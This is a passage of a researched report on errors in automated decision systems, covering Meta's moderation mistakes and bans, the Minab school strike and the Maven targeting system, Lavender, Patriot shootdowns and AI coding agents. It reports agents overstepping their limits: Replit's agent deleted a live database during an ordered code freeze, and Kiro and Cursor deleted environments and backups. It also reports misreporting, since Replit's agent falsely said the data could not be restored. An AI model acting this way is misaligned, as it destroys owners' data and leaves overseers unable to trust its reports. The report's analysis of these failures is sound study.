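Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This figure divides the same mistakes by all posts instead of all removals, much as Deloitte got a tiny error rate for the Australian welfare system by choosing a very large denominator. The number of mistaken removals gives a better sense of scale. According to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Meta counted more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Together, these average more than half a million a day.

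### What a sample can show, and what it misses

The platforms' best argument is that nobody could make these decisions one at a time. People post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter. Meta would need more than three million full-time reviewers to spend 30 seconds on each of 200 billion posts a quarter. Platforms keep records of individual removals, and in the EU they send the reasons to a public database, but no manager could learn how well moderation works by reading millions of entries, so a company this size has to rely on samples and error rates.

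Meta's *Precision* describes how the company checks whether its removals were correct. Staff take a sample of posts that Meta has acted on and judge again whether each one broke the rules. Two people may review the same post, with a third to break a tie. Meta uses the share of correct removals in the sample to estimate the share among all removals, with a range to allow for sampling error.

The method needs few posts. Suppose a platform removes 100 million posts, and staff recheck a random 10,000 of them and find that 9,100 were removed correctly. The precision of all 100 million removals is then very likely between 90.4% and 91.6%. Rechecking a million posts would narrow the range but would hardly change what the platform should do. The hypothetical lender with its cut-off of 580 made no such check, but it could have reread a few hundred refused applications each year and learned roughly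 how many it should have approved.

A sample of this kind would probably have missed the Colombian cartoon, though. Suppose a mistaken bank entry caused 2,000 of the 100 million removals. A random sample of 10,000 removals would have an 82% chance of including none of them. If one did turn up, it would be a single mistake among about 900, and nothing about it would show that its cause was different from the others'. The 210 successful appeals were all about one image. A platform therefore needs to count appeals for each rule or bank entry to find where its mistakes are, in addition to using samples to estimate how often it is wrong.

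Sample results also depend on the people who do the labelling. In 2025 Meta reported an apparent rise in nudity on its platforms, largely because retrained reviewers were labelling samples differently. In March 2026 it announced that it was also using AI to help measure how much violating content remains online. This could make measurement more consistent, but if similar models remove posts and measure what remains, both may make the same mistakes.

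The argument from volume is weaker for removals than for posts in general. Meta's figures imply roughly half a billion removals in the third quarter of 2025. At 30 seconds each, about 8,000 full-time reviewers could have checked them all. That would have been expensive, but Meta's revenue that year was $201 billion. A stronger defence of automation is that human reviewers make mistakes too, as they did with the cartoon. Meta says its newest AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human reviewers and catch 10% more violations.

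### Wrongful account bans in 2025 and 2026

Meta's precision figure covers pieces of content, so it does not show how often the company bans people by mistake. Most of the public evidence on mistaken bans comes from users and journalists.

In June 2025 Meta admitted that a "technical error" had suspended some Facebook Groups. One had more than 680,000 members, who shared jokes about insects, and Meta cited its rules on dangerous organizations in a message to the founder. The company denied that there was a wider problem, according to the BBC's *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem*.

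More than 500 people then told the BBC about their own bans, many of them for supposed child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a former teacher whom Instagram banned in May 2025. He appealed, and a human moderator apparently confirmed the ban in June. Instagram restored his account and apologised at the end of July, but banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case.

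In March 2026, Meta gave AI a larger role in both bans and appeals. The Oversight Board's co-chairs thought this could bring significant benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations, if the technology met its goals (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). That month Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, learned that Meta had marked her accounts for deletion over fraud. An automated appeal failed a week later, and Meta told her she could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for explanations and human review, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). Meta said its older tools, not the new ones, had banned the five accounts the *New York Times* had asked about.

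A petition can't show how common wrongful bans are, and some people who say they were wrongly banned will have deserved the ban. The reversals are better evidence, because when Meta restores an account only after a journalist calls, its ordinary appeals process has missed something.

The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments, largely along the same lines, when it first considered a permanent ban. It upheld that ban in June 2026 because the account holder had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had overlooked these threats until the journalist complained to employees she knew, so its systems had also missed an account that Meta should have banned. The Board wrote that an appeal is not effective if it runs the same decision through the same automated process. It issued this as a principle because the case was a pilot and came with no formal recommendations.

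By then, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of 2026 (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*).

On 17 October 2026, Meta's software suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that was holding protests against President Trump across the country that day. A Meta vice president first said that the account had been posting, sharing or commenting far more often than normal. A day later he said that an AI tool had been reading profiles and posts through the account at about four times the normal rate, and that a security system had mistaken this for a bot, according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026). An automated review had reversed the suspension after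 about an hour, but Meta's first public explanation of its own decision was wrong.

In the same month, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two presidential candidates equally, after President Lula's campaign complained that the company was restricting his posts. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either side. It told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Electoral prosecutors replied that Meta had still not given the court the required explanation of how its AI tool treated posts about each candidate.

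## Military targeting: the strike on a school in Minab

People inside a building that a military has put on its target list by mistake don't know it is listed, so they can't appeal as users wrongly banned by Meta can. Only the military can catch the error in time. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

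US forces planned the campaign with an AI-supported program, the Maven Smart System, and critics quickly blamed AI for the strike. Most of the evidence so far suggests the cause was an old database record that nobody had corrected. It is still unclear what part, if any, Maven played in choosing the school as a target, and the military may not be able to find out.

### From a database record to a strike

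A deliberate target is a fixed site that the military selects in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual process, based on interviews with former military leaders. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains a target list that the US has compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list and would remove any site they knew to be a school. Reviewers look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can have software compare satellite images to look for changes.

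The target list depends on intelligence records. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both MIDB and its automated replacement, MARS, which is years behind schedule. Target vetting, a separate and optional process, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A commander then decides whether to strike and must distinguish military sites from civilian ones.

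Maven brings much of this work into one program. The data analytics company Palantir built it under a $1.3 billion contract, according to Air Force Times. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, and it can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. In a video described by KTVZ, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, showed potential targets moving straight into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Staff had previously moved them by hand between eight or nine systems.

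| Step | What people do | What Maven does |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Analysts describe a site in a database | Brings data from many sources together |
| Nomination | Centcom puts the site on its target list | Suggests possible targets and ranks them |
| Checking | Lawyers and reviewers confirm that the site is military | Keeps the target in a single workflow |
| Planning | Staff match weapons to the target | Recommends weapons and drafts the strike plan |
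| Approval | A commander decides whether to strike | Shows leaders the proposed targets |

None of these functions would by itself correct an outdated record. If the database lists a school as a naval building, the program can rank it and propose a missile for it, just as it can for an actual naval building.

Accounts differ on what Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, contributed. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents for Maven. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts could describe the same work. A point of interest becomes a target when an officer accepts it, and how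 much the officer contributes depends on how closely they examine it.

### How the school stayed on the list

The record was once correct. The school building had belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force, until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence and a separate school entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

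An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The Los Angeles Times found that this tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

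The American military therefore had the right information, but it did not reach the staff who needed it. Information was similarly not shared between the lawyers and the policy staff at DEWR, the Australian employment department. In Minab, a link between two databases might have been enough to pass the information on. Even without one, the school was easy to find, since it had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

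In July CNN reported a more serious failure. Its sources said senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets and prompted users to verify old information again. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two of the sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The sources believed ignoring the warnings directly contributed to the strike on the school.

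If the anonymous sources are right, this was nearly the reverse of automation bias, because the software gave a warning and people with the authority to stop overrode it. Their published accounts don't show whether the warning was attached to the school's own record or only to the Iranian data in general. The difference matters because dismissing a specific alert about one building is a worse mistake than accepting that much of a large database is old.

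It is also unclear whether Centcom carried out the optional vetting. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, the program behind the system, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also described targeting as a neglected career and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

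The Pentagon's lists of protected sites might have been another safeguard. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian harm, told the Associated Press that colleagues knew these "no-strike lists" were out of date. He said an office that Congress had ordered the Pentagon to create was updating them until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. Bryant had worked at the office and may want to defend it, but the failure to identify a school that had a website is consistent with his account.

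Some early reports were less clear about what had happened. One person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that an arms depot in the same area was a target, but did not know whether the US had hit the school by mistake or had thought it was the depot. Another said that there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list". Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a report that Centcom officers had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data, which would explain how the missile could hit exactly where they aimed it and still hit the wrong building.

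### The morning of the strike

The Associated Press reconstructed the morning from video, satellite images and interviews. News that bombs were falling on Tehran reached the school after about 9:40, and staff began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that schools were closing nationwide. One father collected his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was coming. The man left with his son for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

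Several munitions hit the compound and struck at least five buildings, but the Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. Fragments that Iran's state broadcaster showed appear consistent with a Tomahawk, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, though CNN could not confirm that the fragments came from the school.

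Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm in conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead. They include 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, of whom 26 worked at the school and five were parents. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168 to allow for deaths it could not verify. News outlets report the Iranian state media figure differently. The Associated Press gives it as 168 dead in all, while CNN and The New Arab give it as 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch. The Airwars count is probably the most reliable because it is based on identifying each victim.

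### Did AI choose the school?

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. Air Force Times reports that 46 Senate Democrats had asked for similar information days earlier. American investigators also examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame, according to the New York Times.

Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare satellite images and search far more public information than a human analyst can. The military's AI tools were also designed mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while the Guard base was a fixed site that analysts had known about for years.

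This is good evidence that a person made the original error. But it shows only what software could have done if someone had used it to check the building. Maven was available that day and did not prevent the strike. According to Albergotti, it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images.

One analyst quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) said an AI error was possible, but that outsiders could not judge without knowing what intelligence the system received and how it generated targets. Another accepted that AI might have played a role, but said the failure was ultimately human if nobody had updated the intelligence.

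The two explanations are compatible. Analysts could have left the school in the database as a naval building, and Maven could then have helped turn their error into a strike by ranking that building among the sites to hit first. No public evidence shows that this happened, but senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify priority targets in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

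Other critics are more concerned about speed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

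Speed does not fully explain the failure at Minab, however. The US had spent decades compiling its list, so nobody had to check each target in 86 seconds. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours of work, which 10 or 11 people working at any given time could have done in the last 48 hours. Finding that many trained people might have been hard, given what Shanahan said about the profession, but the military could have done it or started earlier. Faster planning software makes such checks look slow, which may be why commanders were tempted to skip them.

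The US military may not be able to say what AI contributed to a particular strike, even when it investigates that strike. In March 2026 Airwars and the *Independent* asked about a strike in which the US had acknowledged killing a civilian. A US military spokesperson replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Yet Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The military apparently knows that it uses the software in nearly every strike but doesn't keep records of what the software did in each one.

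Anthropic may not know either whether or how the military used its software to select targets in Iran. Its chief executive said in an interview that he did not know, according to Amnesty International USA. A credit bureau is in a similar position when it sells a score without knowing how lenders use it. Answering the lawmakers' questions about Minab would require a record of who or what nominated the building, which data the nomination was based on, and what the reviewers saw before they approved it.

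David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process leading to a strike and AI that controls it. That distinction is useful, but the test of whether a system supports or controls the process has to be how often officers reject the targets it suggests, not whether a commander still gives the order.

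### An investigation that remains unpublished

Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, the first two stages of a standard damage assessment indicated that the US was responsible. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation under an officer from outside Centcom. Lawmakers say that officer submitted an initial report in April. On 19 May, Centcom's commander said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

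The Pentagon appears not to have published the findings of its investigation by early December. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded their release in July. In October, when the investigation had been almost finished for months, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until at least after the 3 November elections.

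Political leaders have also cast doubt on findings that their own officials had described to reporters. President Trump said in June that he did not think the US was responsible. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but said he did not think a report could be conclusive. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

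The standard assessment has a third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the available intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered it. Cohen's sources said this was unprecedented for such a notable strike and that the review could have gone ahead alongside the formal investigation. A US official disagreed, saying the investigation was meant to replace the review because the case needed someone independent of the agencies involved. The official also said the report was delayed because the failures went back years and required further examination.

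Independence is a reasonable concern, since the DIA supplied the old data, but it does not explain why Centcom restricted access to the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers. According to Cohen's sources, commanders who were still launching strikes could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes. If an old record had put another school or clinic on the target list, the people choosing that target might not have known what the military had learned in Minab.

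No rule required the military to pause, either. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* points out that the Pentagon made Maven a program of record in March, which gave it long-term status, without requiring a halt and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Some of Meta's teams adopted a rule of this kind for images, the appeals circuit breaker. A military version could suspend strikes on targets with equally old records until analysts had checked them. Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war already require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target.

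### Early Maven in Somalia

The US military began using Maven's software years before the war with Iran. Project Maven trained AI models on drone video to recognise people, vehicles and other objects. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took over. In December 2017 the military introduced the software at Baledogle, an airbase for US special forces in Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

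Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. In November 2026, Shabibi compared the two years before the software arrived with the two years after, in an analysis Airwars produced with the Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the results.

| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
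| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier period's rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, the later period's 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a rise to about 0.52 deaths per strike. Chance could explain some of that rise, because only about nine strikes in the earlier period reportedly harmed civilians.

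The comparison cannot show that Maven caused either change. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

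Nobody outside the military can separate these causes, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. With that information, researchers could compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, from the same months and under the same rules. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes more modestly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir says its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

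According to Manson, the software's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%, in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of video from there. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts.

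Shabibi also describes a case in which the software's role is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who later told NPR that they were friends driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. The software seems to have detected a real vehicle, but the commander could not tell from the detection who was inside. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

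### Lavender and the length of a human review

Israel's Lavender system reportedly assessed people instead of buildings. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers were quoted in an investigation by the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

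One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the investigation, the army had checked a sample and found that Lavender identified people correctly about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake, and checking their sex would have caught very few of them. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

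The number of suspects also depended on the army's cut-off, which officers said changed. Lowering it would have added people to the list without any new information about them.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes a statement that the army's information systems are "merely tools" for analysts.

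The army's rules and the officers' accounts could both be accurate. Analysts might have been required to examine each target and still have spent only 20 seconds on it, just as the invented lender's officers formally confirmed refusals they had not read. The investigation relies on anonymous testimony and does not establish how long every officer took. Records of how long officers spent on each name, what they opened and how often they rejected a name would do much to settle the dispute, but the army has not published any.

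### The Patriot shootdowns

Militaries relied on automatic classification long before today's AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The Patriot's computer classifies objects partly by how they fly. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the operators believed that their own battery was under attack. In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry, which concluded that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably also failed.

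The operators had about a minute to decide. According to the board, the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on how to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile, so the board's criticism applies more to the software and training than to the crew.

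In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of the Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people might react too slowly. But in Iraq there were few enemy missiles, and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, even a very low error rate was likely to result in a death.

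The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control. To use that control well, operators would also need information from sources other than the computer's own classification. The battery that shot down the Tornado had little such information because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. Its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.

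## AI agents: choices made inside broad permissions

A company that uses an AI agent may not know in advance what kinds of decision the agent will make, whereas the crew of a Patriot battery knew that its computer classified aircraft, even if they could not tell when it was wrong. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions in other software, such as reading files, sending emails or running commands on a server. Its owner gives it a goal and access rights, and the agent chooses the steps.

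*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency if it acts directly in the world, pursues goals over a long period, and needs little human intervention or instruction about how to reach them. By this definition, a credit-scoring system has very little agency because it only makes predictions.

### Why nobody can list the decisions beforehand

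Suppose the hypothetical lender tells an agent to clear 400 incomplete loan applications by Friday. The agent can read the files, email applicants and change the status of an application. It asks all 400 applicants for their missing payslips, waits two days, and closes the files of the 150 who have not replied. They don't get a loan, although nobody at the lender wrote a rule to refuse applicants who don't reply within two days. Next month the agent might wait five days, or take the missing income figure from an old file.

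When software applied the cut-off of 580, a programmer could find the number, but an agent's choices can't be found until it has run. If an agent has ten permitted actions and a task takes five steps, it could combine them in 100,000 sequences. Most of these would be senseless, but no manager could review them all to find the ones that matter.

But the lender can list the agent's access rights. Permission to change an application's status includes permission to close it, and therefore to refuse the applicant. An employee who thought about that permission for a few minutes might have foreseen the problem, even without knowing how the agent would use it.

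### The Replit agent and the live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit. Replit users describe a program in ordinary language and an agent writes it. After nine days the agent deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. According to SaaStr, the database contained records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

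Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated the order to the agent eleven times in capital letters. But SaaStr found that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and the agent still had full access to the live data. Lemkin's team had not realized that the preview and live versions of the app used the same database. They did not know that, in delegating the writing of code, they had also given the agent the power to delete customer records.

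The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Fortune (2025) reports that when he questioned the agent, it also wrote that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. That account is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model will produce an explanation when someone asks for one, and this agent had just given Lemkin a wrong answer about recovery. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told users that the agent gave that wrong answer because it lacked access to the proper internal documents.

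Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced separate databases for development and live use, better recovery tools, and a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. Replit's documentation now describes a separate production database for each published app. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the more convincing remedy because it protects live data even if the agent ignores an instruction.

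### Kiro and the cloud outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had played a part in an outage at AWS, the company's cloud division, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, that the tool had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption had lasted 13 hours. Amazon disputes that the case was about AI.

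Amazon replied that user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", caused the outage, not AI. The outage affected a single service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, and users configure which actions it can take, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

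The critics' account is also about permissions. Amazon employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same access. In this case the engineer did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires. Afterwards, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Amazon is right that narrower access would have prevented the outage. Its argument that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action is less persuasive. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody has written the deletion into it. An engineer can ask an agent for a repair and get a deletion, so the same access rights carry a different risk when an agent has them. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The risk may be small, but the company would need to compare similar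 tasks done with and without agents to know.

The two sides also disagree about a second incident, which employees said involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer. In its public statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. One senior employee described the outages as small but "entirely foreseeable". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers had been encouraging engineers to use the tool, with a target of 80% weekly use.

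On 24 April 2026 the start-up PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database and the backups stored with it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that Cursor, a coding agent, deleted them while doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent used an access token that also worked on the live system. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting platform, Railway, let a single command erase the data and the backups without asking for confirmation.

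| Incident | What the owner wanted | What the access rights allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An app, then a halt to all changes | Deleting live customer records |
| Kiro, December 2025 (as reported) | Certain changes to a cloud service | Deleting its environment without a second approval |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine task in a test system | Deleting the live database and its backups |

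These incidents became public because something broke, so they cannot show how often agents take steps their owners did not foresee. An agent that quietly closed 150 loan files would probably attract less attention than one that deleted a database.

### When approvals pile up

Peer review, Amazon's remedy, works only if reviewers have time for it. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI tools. In that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Even on Amazon's account, a person could have caught the error and did not. As with the school in Minab, people acted on an old record that nobody had corrected.

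An internal Amazon document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Roytburg also cites a note in which a senior manager promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

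The best evidence on what happens to review comes from a study of an unnamed software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI, measured by the number of pull requests merged, or accepted into the company's software.

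Output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI was probably not responsible for the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with colleagues' output in the same months, and their main estimate of the gain was about 1.5 times. They could not randomise who used the tools, so the size of the gain remains uncertain.

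The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, partly because more developers were contributing, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these percentages with the growth in pull requests gives a rough estimate of the workload.

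| Type of review | Per 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Equivalent in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviews with comments also became slower, with the slowest tenth taking at least 114 hours at the peak, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review, and late in the study it let software approve some of them.

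Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against the fear that quality collapses as soon as people stop checking every change. AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than the same developer's other changes that month, and they spent about 20% longer in review, so reviewers were not just approving them without scrutiny.

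The study cannot show whether people who approved changes without comment had read the code, because a careful reader who finds nothing wrong may also write nothing. It also doesn't show that the unreviewed changes were sound, because a company reverses a change only after somebody notices a fault. DEWR's software cancelled benefits unlawfully for more than two years while passing its tests, and a count of reversals would have stayed low throughout. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

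Some of these changes could create automated decisions. At the invented lender, the change to refuse red applications automatically would have reached the live system through a pull request, probably a short one. A reviewer who approved it without comment might have checked that the code worked but not considered that it would refuse 3,000 people a year.

Public code shows a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and this rate held steady. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for who had contributed them. For changes from a group they call "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in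 early 2024 to below 30%. Heavy automation and light review therefore seem to go together, though this group's changes received less review even before agents were in use.

### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

A company can also have agents check each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a team of agents can make a more dangerous product than one agent using the same model. In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which simulated hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

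The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient, but they could not meet both. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient even if the program treated nobody unnecessarily. The $1,000 budget allowed only 14 treatments, so at least half of the sepsis patients would have been sent home.

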